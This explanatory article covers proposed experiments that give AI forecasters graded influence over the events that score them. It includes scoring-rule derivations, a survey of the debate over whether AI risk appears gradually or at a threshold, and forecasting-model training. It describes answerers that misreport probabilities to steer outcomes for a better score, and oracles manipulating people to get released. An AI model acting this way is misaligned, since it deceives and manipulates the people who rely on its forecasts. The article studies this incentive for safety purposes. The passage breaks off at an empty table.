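# Experiments that give AI answerers graded influence over the outcomes that score them

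## What is a graded-leverage experiment, and which dispute is it meant to settle?

A graded-leverage experiment is a proposed machine-learning experiment in which researchers train a model to answer questions about the future and let its answers influence what happens. They set the strength of that influence in steps, from none to full, and at each step measure how far the model has learned to choose answers for their effect on events. They then plot this measure against the strength of the influence. The shape of the curve bears on a dispute over whether the dangers of very capable question-answering systems would grow gradually, with weak systems showing mild early forms, or would stay absent or invisible up to some level and then appear abruptly.

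### One question, from report to score

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a certain bank will suffer a run before the end of the month. The system is an *answerer*, meaning that its only intended output is answers, and it reports a probability of 30%. A newspaper prints the figure, and some depositors move their money in response, though most do nothing. In a laboratory, a program called a simulator plays the part of the depositors. At the end of the month, someone records the question's *resolution*, z, which is 1 if the run happened and 0 if it didn't. A formula compares 0.30 with z to give a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers like the high-scoring ones more often.

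Nobody asks the model to influence the depositors, but its score depends on how they respond to its report. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws this loop as a graph. The answer affects the world because people read it, the state of the world determines whether the answer was correct, and correctness determines the reward. A system that maximises the reward therefore has an incentive to influence the world. In the paper's example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the prediction.

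Everitt and colleagues were examining *oracle AI*, an older proposal to make a very capable AI safe by letting it act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the assumption most favourable to the proposal, that the confinement is perfect, and find that the problem remains because the answers themselves affect the world. The problem is worse when the oracle has a lot of freedom in phrasing, because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, it may choose a phrasing that makes its own answer come true. Asking only for a probability removes that freedom, so the oracle can influence the outcome only through the number it gives, and a researcher can set how strong that influence is.

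### Scores that reward honesty, and forecasts that move events

A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster maximises, on average, by reporting the true probability. With p for the reported probability, two common ones are:

- Brier score: −(p − z)²
- log score: ln p if z = 1, and ln(1 − p) if z = 0

The best possible Brier score and the best possible log score are both zero. Suppose the true chance of a bank run is 0.3 and no depositor ever sees the forecast. Reporting 0.3 earns an average Brier score of 0.3 × (−0.49) + 0.7 × (−0.09) = −0.21. Reporting 0.1 earns 0.3 × (−0.81) + 0.7 × (−0.01) = −0.25, which is worse. The log score ranks the two reports the same way, at −0.61 and −0.76. The log score also matters in practice because it is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in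 *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) report that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper and that most work since has made it tacitly. A forecast that does affect the event is called a *performative prediction*, a term that Perdomo and colleagues brought into machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, gives the everyday example of a navigation system whose fastest route out of a concert stops being the fastest once enough drivers take it.

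A performative forecast can still be accurate if it allows for its own effect. Such an accurate forecast is called a *fixed point*. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated fictional companies for which publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6, predicting 6 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. Predicting 10.5 leads to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so that prediction is accurate.

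Some situations have no fixed point. In a stylised Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half. Many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing, so every possible forecast turns out wrong. Other situations have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a bank whose chance of a run depends on the published forecast, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Accuracy alone cannot decide among the three, though which one is published matters a great deal to the depositors.

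### Leverage as a dial

These examples are awkward material for an experiment, because the accurate answer itself shifts, vanishes or multiplies under the forecast's influence. A simpler model avoids this. Let b be the *baseline probability*, the chance of the event if the report had no effect. Let q be the *outcome probability*, the chance once the report has had its effect. *Leverage*, written α, runs from 0 to 1 and fixes how strongly the report counts:

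q = (1 − α)b + αp

A simulator can implement this with a weighted coin. With probability α, the event happens with the reported chance p. Otherwise, it happens with the baseline chance b. The report has no effect at α = 0 and fully sets the chance of the event at α = 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same linear rule in their simulations, written p* + α(p − p*), with p* as the baseline b.

Now put p = b. The formula gives q = (1 − α)b + αb = b. An answerer that reports the baseline leaves the chance of the event exactly where it was, at every level of leverage, and its report is accurate at every level too. Turning up the dial never takes the honest answer away. (The simulated companies lack this property because their weights, 0.7 and 0.6, add up to more than one.) For any other report, the distance from the baseline splits into two parts:

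- the shift in the event: q − b = α(p − b)
- the remaining error: p − q = (1 − α)(p − b)

With a baseline of 0.3 and α = 0.5, a report of 0.1 lowers the chance of a run to 0.2, so the report is still off by 0.1. As α grows, the shift in the outcome accounts for more of the gap between the report and the baseline, and the error accounts for less. At α = 1 every report is accurate, so a check on accuracy alone would pass both an honest forecaster and one that controls the outcome.

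The expected scores for the bank question show what this does to the incentive.

| Leverage α | Report p | Outcome probability q | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.54 |

Without leverage, the honest report scores better. With α = 0.5, the lower report scores better under both rules, because it makes the run less likely and an unlikely event is easier to score well on. Choosing 0.1 for that reason is *outcome-shaping*. An answerer that reports 0.1 because it has misjudged the bank moves the depositors just as much, but that is *passive influence*, because the effect played no part in the choice.

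The distinction matters for what it means to call a model a mere predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as one that makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. This description rules out scheming across predictions, but it leaves open what "best" means for a single question whose answer affects its own outcome. In that case, the report closest to the baseline can differ from the report with the highest expected score.

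### Gradual or sudden

On the *continuity view*, the risk from answerers grows gradually, so weak systems show early forms of it. Its defenders mostly argue about AI in general. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around March 2025, says the company no longer sees artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person) as a single discontinuous moment. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", and infers that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues similarly in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone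 Dies"* (2025), argues that continuous progress gives developers "more than one chance to get it right", since smaller accidents would come well before a catastrophe.

Much policy depends on this. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's post biases it towards releasing models unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

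On the *threshold view*, the risk is absent or invisible below some level and then appears abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "Before" for the period when an AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist correction, and "After" for the period when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can run their tests only Before, but the alignment has to hold After, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI that can be safely tested "is operating under a different regime". They compare such testing to trying out a co-worker as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. People in the town are watching him and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence about what he would do with an army.

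This argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. One commenter on Barak's post accepts that the change from one condition to the other is continuous, but says this "does not change the need to generalize across them". Another replies that the two conditions may still be similar in the ways that matter, much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Someone else raises over-optimisation, in which models often look good under a little optimisation pressure but go wrong under more. This last remark is the closest to a claim about dose, though it could describe either a gradual or a sudden decline.

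The main disagreement is over whether bad propensities would show in weaker systems first. Defenders of continuity expect that they would, though they concede that people might see the warnings and explain them away. Their opponents reply that a system clever enough to wait would hide its propensities until it no longer gained anything by waiting.

The oracle literature contains elements of both pictures. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that very weak manipulative oracles already exist "in some sense", and cite news aggregators that reinforce their users' opinions. But their formal model assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle and at least one possible output that would get it released. The oracle picks that output because release brings the maximum reward. The model does not cover partial or clumsy versions of this behaviour.

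To test whether a change is "continuous", we also need to specify what it is measured against. MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, complains in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI left the meaning of the word unclear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but allows that the same rise could look like a large jump over calendar time if those inputs surged. A graded-leverage experiment measures change against α, and tests a particular behaviour instead of general capability.

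### The experiment in outline

The researchers start with simulated questions whose baselines, b, they know. The answerer sees evidence for estimating b, but not b itself. The researchers choose several levels of leverage, say 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and train a separate copy of the same starting model at each level, because a single model moved up through the levels would carry over habits from earlier ones. The questions, scoring rule and amount of training are the same for every copy. In each run, the copy makes several attempts, or *rollouts*, at a question. The simulator draws each attempt's outcome from the q that the attempt's report produces, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

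Before training starts, the researchers choose one measure of outcome-shaping and apply it at every level of leverage. One simple option is the average distance by which reports depart from b in the direction that raises the expected score, minus the same average for the copy trained at α = 0. The subtraction removes forecasting bias unrelated to leverage. Plotting the results against α gives a *dose-response curve*, a term borrowed from pharmacology. Experiments published so far have come close to this design, but none has run all of it.

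The continuity view would suggest that outcome-shaping starts at low leverage and increases gradually, with no sharp change between neighbouring levels, while the threshold view would suggest almost none at low levels and then a steep rise. None of the writers above forecast the results of this experiment, so both expectations are inferences from what they wrote about AI in general. The inference is looser for Yudkowsky and Soares, who could accept a perfectly smooth curve because every level of a laboratory experiment falls "Before" in their sense. How far such a curve would apply to superintelligent systems is a further question. The inference is also imperfect for Barak, whose argument concerns a succession of increasingly capable models, whereas the basic design varies only the leverage of a single model. Researchers could also test the effect of capability by repeating the experiment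 at every leverage level with larger models and checking whether the curve changes shape or only shifts.

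## What would a perfect score-maximiser do as its leverage rises?

Suppose an answerer knows the baseline probability b, the leverage α and the scoring rule, and always gives the report with the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report *performatively optimal*. Plotting the report's distance from b against α gives the ideal curve that the incentives alone would produce. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that some training methods adjust the report while treating the outcome as fixed, so a trained model may fall well short of this curve. Researchers can learn little from a sudden rise in a trained model's curve until they know whether the ideal curve has one too.

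### Error and uncertainty

Reverse the sign of the Brier score, so that it becomes a penalty. On average, the penalty is the sum of two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the error, the squared gap between the report p and the outcome probability q. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which peaks at 0.25 when q is one half and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. Without leverage, q stays at b whatever the answerer reports, so the report affects only the error. An answerer with leverage can accept some error to make the event more predictable. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) call this the error–uncertainty trade-off in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*.

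Take a question with a baseline of 0.6 and leverage of 0.4.

| Report p | Outcome probability q | Error | Uncertainty | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.2320 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.2400 |

Reporting 0.8 beats honesty. Reporting 1.0 overdoes it, and the extra error eats up the whole gain.

Even an answerer that can barely move the event usually scores best by misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the same linear model of influence and proves that, for any strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, the honest report is never optimal when α is above zero and b is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1. Error grows with the square of the distortion, while uncertainty falls in proportion to it, so a small enough distortion removes more uncertainty than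 it adds error. At α = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, raising the report from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.00008 of error and removes about 0.0002 of uncertainty.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) explains the same effect with a betting market. A trader who thinks an event is likely buys shares that pay out if it happens, and stops when the price reaches their estimate of its probability. But if buying shares makes the event more likely, the trader has a reason to keep buying at a small loss, because each purchase raises the value of the shares they already hold.

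### The ideal curve under the Brier score

Substituting q = (1 − α)b + αp into the penalty gives

¼ + (1 − 2α)(p − ½)² − 2(1 − α)(b − ½)(p − ½)

As a function of p, this is U-shaped as long as α is below one half, and the bottom of the U is at

p − ½ = (1 − α)(b − ½) / (1 − 2α)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the best report is 1, and if it gives a value below 0, the best report is 0. At α = ½ the U flattens into a straight line, and above ½ it turns upside down, so the penalty is lowest at one of the two ends. For any baseline other than one half, that is the end nearer the baseline. Tsoy and colleagues published the full solution in 2025, for outcomes coded as −½ and ½. Chan had already derived the solution for α below ½ as a special case of a model that also penalises the forecaster for detected misreporting.

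The numbers below are new calculations from this formula, again for a baseline of 0.6. The last column shows how much the expected score improves over that of the honest report. According to Tsoy and colleagues' results, this improvement is (b − ½)²α²/(1 − 2α) until the report reaches its limit.

| Leverage α | Best report p | Outcome probability q | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
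| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.601 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.607 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.623 | 0.0023 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.0080 |
| 0.444 | 1.00 | 0.778 | 0.0178 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.0400 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.1400 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.2400 |

The report rises without a jump between α = 0 and α = 1, but very unevenly. Its slope against leverage is (b − ½)/(1 − 2α)², which for this question is 0.1 at the start and 8.1 just before the report reaches 1. The report then stays at 1 over the upper half of the leverage range, while the outcome probability keeps rising linearly with α. At full leverage the baseline no longer affects the outcome, and reports of 0 and 1 earn the same perfect score.

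The incentive is tiny when α is low, but the gain grows 64-fold between α = 0.1 and α = 0.4. An ideal maximiser pursues a gain of 0.0001 as readily as one of 0.1. A real model may not, which is a good reason not to expect it to follow the curve closely at low α.

The leverage at which the best report reaches 0 or 1 depends heavily on the baseline. For b above one half it is α = 2(1 − b)/(3 − 2b), and for b below one half the same expression holds with 1 − b in place of b. For the bank question from the previous section, with a baseline of 0.3, the best report reaches 0 at α = 0.375. It is therefore still 0 at α = 0.5, with an expected score of −0.15, compared with −0.17 for the report of 0.1 in the earlier table. Rare events need very little leverage, so with a baseline of 1 in 100, a leverage of 0.02 is enough to make "0%" the best answer.

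### A baseline of one half

At b = 0.5 the event is as uncertain as it can be. A slight push in either direction barely reduces the uncertainty, so the argument for small distortions no longer applies. If the report moves a distance x from one half, the error grows by (1 − α)²x² and the uncertainty falls by α²x². The honest report scores best as long as 1 − α exceeds α, that is, up to α = ½.

At a leverage of exactly ½, every report earns the same expected score, −0.25. Just above ½, reports of 0 and 1 are tied for best. A report of 0 moves the outcome probability from 0.5 to about 0.25, and a report of 1 moves it to about 0.75. So the ideal curve does have a threshold here, with no distortion below it and the greatest possible distortion above it, even though the answerer's abilities and goal are the same on both sides. An experimenter who only averaged the reports could miss the change,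 because equal numbers of 0s and 1s average 0.5.

When the baseline is close to one half, the best report behaves much as it does in the special case of exactly one half. With b = 0.51, the best report is only 0.53 at α = 0.4 and 0.56 at α = 0.45, but it reaches 1 at α = 0.495. In an experiment with a few widely spaced levels of leverage, nobody could tell this steep rise from a true jump.

Averaging over questions with different baselines smooths this out. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance between the best report and the baseline is α/(4(1 − α)) for leverage α up to one half, and 0.25 above that. (This is also a new calculation.) The average is 0.03 at α = 0.1, 0.08 at α = 0.25 and 0.17 at α = 0.4. The curve bends at one half but does not jump, although the curves for some individual questions nearly do. Its shape therefore depends partly on which questions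 are chosen.

### The log score

Under the log score, an answerer that reports 1 gets an infinitely bad score if the event doesn't happen. Unless α is 1 or the event was certain anyway, this is always possible, so the best report stays short of the extremes. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld regard this as a safety advantage of the log score over quadratic scores such as the Brier score.

Setting the slope of the expected log score to zero gives a condition for the best report:

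(1 − α)(p − b) = α p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

The equation has no simple solution for p, but it can be solved numerically. The values below are new calculations. For b = 0.5, each report above one half scores the same as its mirror image below one half.

| Leverage α | b = 0.5, Brier | b = 0.5, log | b = 0.6, Brier | b = 0.6, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
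| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The two rules are hard to tell apart at low leverage. They differ at b = 0.5, where honesty stops being optimal at α = ½ under both, but the log-score report moves away from 0.5 continuously. Just past the threshold, its distance from 0.5 is roughly the square root of 3(2α − 1)/(8α). This curve is vertical at the threshold, so the report rises quickly, reaching 0.62 at α = 0.51. The outcome probability rises more slowly, to 0.56 at α = 0.51, 0.64 at 0.55 and 0.70 at 0.6.

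Once leverage passes one half, a small step away from 0.5 raises the expected score under both the Brier and log rules, but the rules differ farther from 0.5. Under the Brier score, each further step adds more than the last, all the way to the end of the scale. Under the log score, the penalty for being confidently wrong grows faster and faster until moving further no longer raises the expected score.

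For rare events, the log score distorts reports less than the Brier score in absolute terms, but the relative error can still be large. With a baseline of 1 in 100 and α = 0.1, the best report under the log score is about 0.0064, which is off by less than half a percentage point but understates the risk by more than a third. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted inaccuracy in log odds, where the error stays large near 0 and 1.

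An even smaller change to the rule can remove the threshold, so that the distortion begins as soon as there is any leverage. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld construct a strictly proper score that favours one of the two outcomes by adding one point to the Brier score whenever the event happens. An answerer with no leverage can't influence the extra point, so its best report is unchanged, but one with leverage gains by making the event more likely. For a baseline of 0.5, the same algebra as before gives a best report of ½ + α/(2(1 − 2α)), which is 0.56 at α = 0.1, 0.67 at α = 0.2 and 1 from α = ⅓.

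These cases have the same question, answerer and leverage, and differ only in the scoring rule. The ideal curve jumps under the Brier score, rises steeply but without a break under the log score, and rises gradually from zero under the Brier score with a bonus. All three rules are proper, and without leverage they all reward the same report. The scoring rule alone can therefore determine whether the ideal curve jumps, so a jump in an experiment that uses the Brier score on evenly balanced questions would not be evidence that the model's character had changed.

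### How far the best report can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues allow almost any relationship between the reported forecast and the outcome, not just the linear dial. Their results show how far the conclusions about the linear dial still hold in this more general case.

Honesty, in the sense of reporting a fixed point, is almost never optimal. It can be proved that if the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability that the best report is accurate is zero, leaving aside reports at the very edge of the range. An accurate report is best only if two quantities happen to balance exactly, as they do at b = 0.5 on the linear dial.

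They also bound how far the best report can be from the true distribution. With two outcomes, the quadratic score and an influence of strength α, the distance is at most α/√2. This distance counts both outcomes, so the bound for the event's probability alone is α/2. At α = 0.2, for instance, the reported probability can be off by at most 10 percentage points. In their simulations, some baseline reaches the bound at every level up to α = 0.5. For the log score, the corresponding limit is about 0.22α.

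Above one half, the largest possible error under the Brier score shrinks again. On the linear dial it is (1 − α)/2, so it falls from a peak of 0.25 at α = 0.5 to zero at full leverage. An auditor who measured only accuracy would rate the worst cases at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 equally. But at α = 0.75 the answerer has moved the event's probability by 37.5 percentage points, nine times as far as the shift of about 4 points at α = 0.25.

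With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can partly solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the strength of influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the score-maximising report as close to accurate as desired. However, their rule makes accuracy matter much more at some probabilities than at others, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has some such unevenness. For an influence of 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, their rule makes accuracy near a probability of ⅔ matter about 360 times as much as accuracy near ½. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about questions with probabilities in the middle of the range.

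With three or more outcomes, even that remedy fails. For any proper score, some relationship between report and outcome makes the best-scoring report inaccurate. When influence is weak, the inaccuracy is at least proportional to the influence. To measure the typical error, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear relationships between a five-outcome forecast and the resulting distribution, and searched for the best report under the quadratic score. They stopped 52 searches that took more than two minutes, which left 948. The average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.100, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138.

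The strength of the influence correlated only weakly with the error, at about 0.31. The distance of the fixed point from an even distribution over the five outcomes had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.41. An experimenter who varied leverage and let the baselines vary too could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

Chan considers a different remedy, auditing forecasters and fining them more the further they stray from the baseline. On the 0.6 question at α = 0.4, an expected fine equal to the squared distance from b would lower the best report from 0.80 to 0.63. No finite fine of this kind lowers it to 0.60, because the fine for a tiny distortion is almost zero. The auditor also needs to know b, which is easy in a simulator but mostly impossible outside one.

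### Which world the answerer prefers

When several reports would all prove accurate, a perfect score-maximiser has no error to trade off against predictability, so it chooses the report that makes the outcome most predictable. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld prove that under a symmetric proper score, the accurate report furthest from one half always scores highest. In the previous section's example of a bank with accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, the expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. The score-maximiser would avoid the 60% forecast but have no reason to prefer a bank that is probably safe to one that is probably doomed. If a run earned it a bonus point, it would choose the 90% forecast.

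People worry about this kind of indifference in far more capable answerers. Hudson (2024) gives the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." The mathematics supports only the claim that a score-maximiser would prefer the more predictable outcome, not that a given answerer could act on that preference.

The preference for predictability can push reports towards one half instead of the extremes. This happens when predicting an outcome makes it less likely, as with the navigation system's fastest route out of the concert. Tsoy and colleagues model such cases with negative values of α. With an α of −0.4 and an undisturbed probability of 0.6, an accurate forecast would be 0.543, but the best-scoring one is 0.533. Understating the event's probability reduces it less than an accurate forecast would, so the outcome stays slightly more predictable.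 An experiment that tested only for exaggerated confidence would miss this kind of outcome-shaping.

An answerer that cares about later scores can still gain by distorting its forecast when people react only after the current outcome is settled. In Tsoy and colleagues' analysis of this case, an answerer scored on one round does best to report honestly. If it is scored on two rounds, it does better to distort the first report so that the second event becomes easier to predict. With α = 0.4, a steady baseline of 0.6 and the second score discounted by a tenth, their formula gives a first report of 0.64.

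### Forecasts that steer a decision

Real forecasts have much of their influence through somebody's decision, which suggests asking for *conditional forecasts*, one for each action the decision-maker might take. If the forecast affects the event only through the choice of action, the chance of the event given the action does not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast then always exists, even where issuing an ordinary forecast would make it wrong.

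The incentive problem remains in a new form, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored against an outcome. Hudson and Boeken and colleagues both use an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker wants an event that has a 0.5 chance of happening under action A and a 0.25 chance under action B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance under A is only 0.2, the decision-maker picks B. The accurate forecast for B then scores −0.19 on average, and the false forecast for A is never scored. Lying also gives a better expected log score, −0.56 compared with −0.69 for honesty.

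In this example the decision-maker always follows the forecast. In a graded version, the decision-maker follows it with probability α and otherwise tosses a coin between A and B, so false forecasts are sometimes tested. The ideal curve then looks nothing like the earlier ones. A new calculation with the Brier score shows that honesty is optimal up to α = √5 − 2, or about 0.24, where the best forecasts jump. The forecast for A drops from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the forecast for B rises from 0.25 to just above that, which changes the ranking. This jump comes from the ranking rather than from a baseline of one half. A small lie that leaves the ranking unchanged gains nothing, so the forecaster has no reason to lie unless the lie is big enough to change the decision.

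Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning does not, in general, fix the usual scoring rules. Two repairs change what the score measures. In one, Hudson has two or more forecasters compete, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains from it. If the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

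Boeken and colleagues instead remove the uncertainty term from the score. The principal collects several outcomes under the same forecast, estimates how uncertain the event is, and penalises the answerer only for the error. For the Brier score, two outcomes for each action that occurs are enough for an unbiased estimate. With a real bank, researchers can see only once whether a run happens that month, but in a simulator they can replay the month as often as they like. On the linear dial, this leaves an expected penalty of (1 − α)²(p − b)², which is lowest at the honest report for every level of leverage below 1. At α = 1, the penalty is zero whatever the answerer says.

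## When does training on resolved questions teach a model to use its leverage?

Developers now train language models to forecast by scoring their answers against what happened. The direction in which each training step changes the model depends on the training algorithm as well as the scoring rule. A model can therefore train on a score that rewards influence and never move towards the ideal curve. It will move towards that curve only if its answers can affect the outcomes and the algorithm credits the resulting gain in score to the answer that caused it.

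### How language models learn to forecast

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a date before it closed, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The reward was based on the Brier score, or was −1 if the answer contained no readable probability. In a second round, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, an ensemble of seven answers from their best model had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

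*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. A separate language model looked up the outcomes. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a higher error of 0.211.

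In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a model search the web while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. They report that it scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 test questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better), but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those the market had not settled, and they withheld the market price. Calibration improved more clearly, as the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the search, and has the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolves. On its main test, the Brier error, summed here over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

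None of these models had any leverage during training. The events had already happened, so no answer could change them, and α was zero for questions about bank runs as well as the weather. The researchers worry instead that the outcome could affect the answer, because a misdated article could reveal what happened. Afifi and colleagues pass every retrieved page through three filters to prevent this. Such a leak inflates a model's accuracy but gives it no influence over events.

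*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a LessWrong post, uses the term "consequence-blind" for training on data that do not depend on the model's own actions. The post discusses pretraining on human text, but its argument also applies to resolved questions. If the data stay the same whatever the model does, training does not reward the model for steering outcomes. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as "independent of the model", and a proof in *AlphaBet* assumes that the model's reports and the outcome are independent given the evidence. This independence holds for resolved questions because the outcome is settled before the model answers, but for live questions it is an assumption that may fail.

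### How live questions could add leverage

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on live questions. Each evening, its system issues about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes Brier scores and updates the model. It discards questions whose outcomes it cannot find in time, which were about 36% of the total over five days of observation. Three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training.

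The model could have leverage because the events are still open when it answers. Its leverage was probably close to zero in practice, since the system stores the forecasts until the outcomes arrive and the training loop has no step that publishes them. If a developer did publish them, the forecasts could influence the outcomes, as in the example of the bank and its depositors. The amount of leverage would vary greatly between questions. A forecast can't change the weather in Dallas, but FutureWorld's benchmark also includes questions about which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and a speaker who had seen the forecast could easily use or avoid a word.

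A model could also gain leverage over the source of the "right answer". In *Future-as-Label*, the model that looks up outcomes never sees the forecasts. If it did, a confident forecast might influence its answer in doubtful cases, changing the recorded resolution but not the event. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, scored models against the current Polymarket price of 512 unresolved questions, because a single yes or no is a noisy guide to a probability. If a developer read the price only after traders had seen the forecast, the model could raise its score by moving the price. Moving the price of a thinly traded contract is far easier than changing the result of an election. Levy chose the questions with the most trading, whose prices would be hardest to move.

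A developer can also remove the outcome from the reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another language model grade the quality of the search, the evidence and the reasoning, without telling it what happened. Their best version had a squared error of 0.151 on 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, lower than that of the much larger models they compared it with. Under this reward, the model gains nothing by influencing the event, though it may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Chai and colleagues chose this reward because outcomes arrive late and are weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

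### The pull towards accuracy and the pull towards influence

If an answerer has leverage on the linear dial q = (1 − α)b + αp and is rewarded by the Brier score, what it learns depends on whether the training treats the outcome as something the report could have changed.

Supervised learning on resolved questions does not teach a model to use its leverage. It treats the recorded outcome z as a constant and moves the report p towards it. The slope of the score −(p − z)² with respect to p is then 2(z − p), which averages 2(q − p) over many outcomes, where q is the probability of the event given the report. The report therefore stops moving at a fixed point, where p equals q. Treutlein and Hudson state this result in their paper's title. On the linear dial, the only fixed point at any leverage below 1 is the baseline.

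Reinforcement learning can work differently. When the simulator draws each attempt's outcome from the q that its own report produced, as in the experiment outlined earlier, the report on average follows the slope of the expected score itself. The expected score is −p² + 2pq − q, and q rises by α for each unit that p rises, so the slope is

2(q − p) + α(2p − 1)

The term 2(q − p) is the same pull towards accuracy as in supervised learning. The term α(2p − 1) is the pull towards influence. It vanishes at p = ½ and otherwise pushes the report away from one half, more strongly as leverage rises and as the report becomes more extreme. For a baseline of 0.6 and leverage of 0.4:

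| Report p | Outcome probability q | Accuracy pull | Influence pull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
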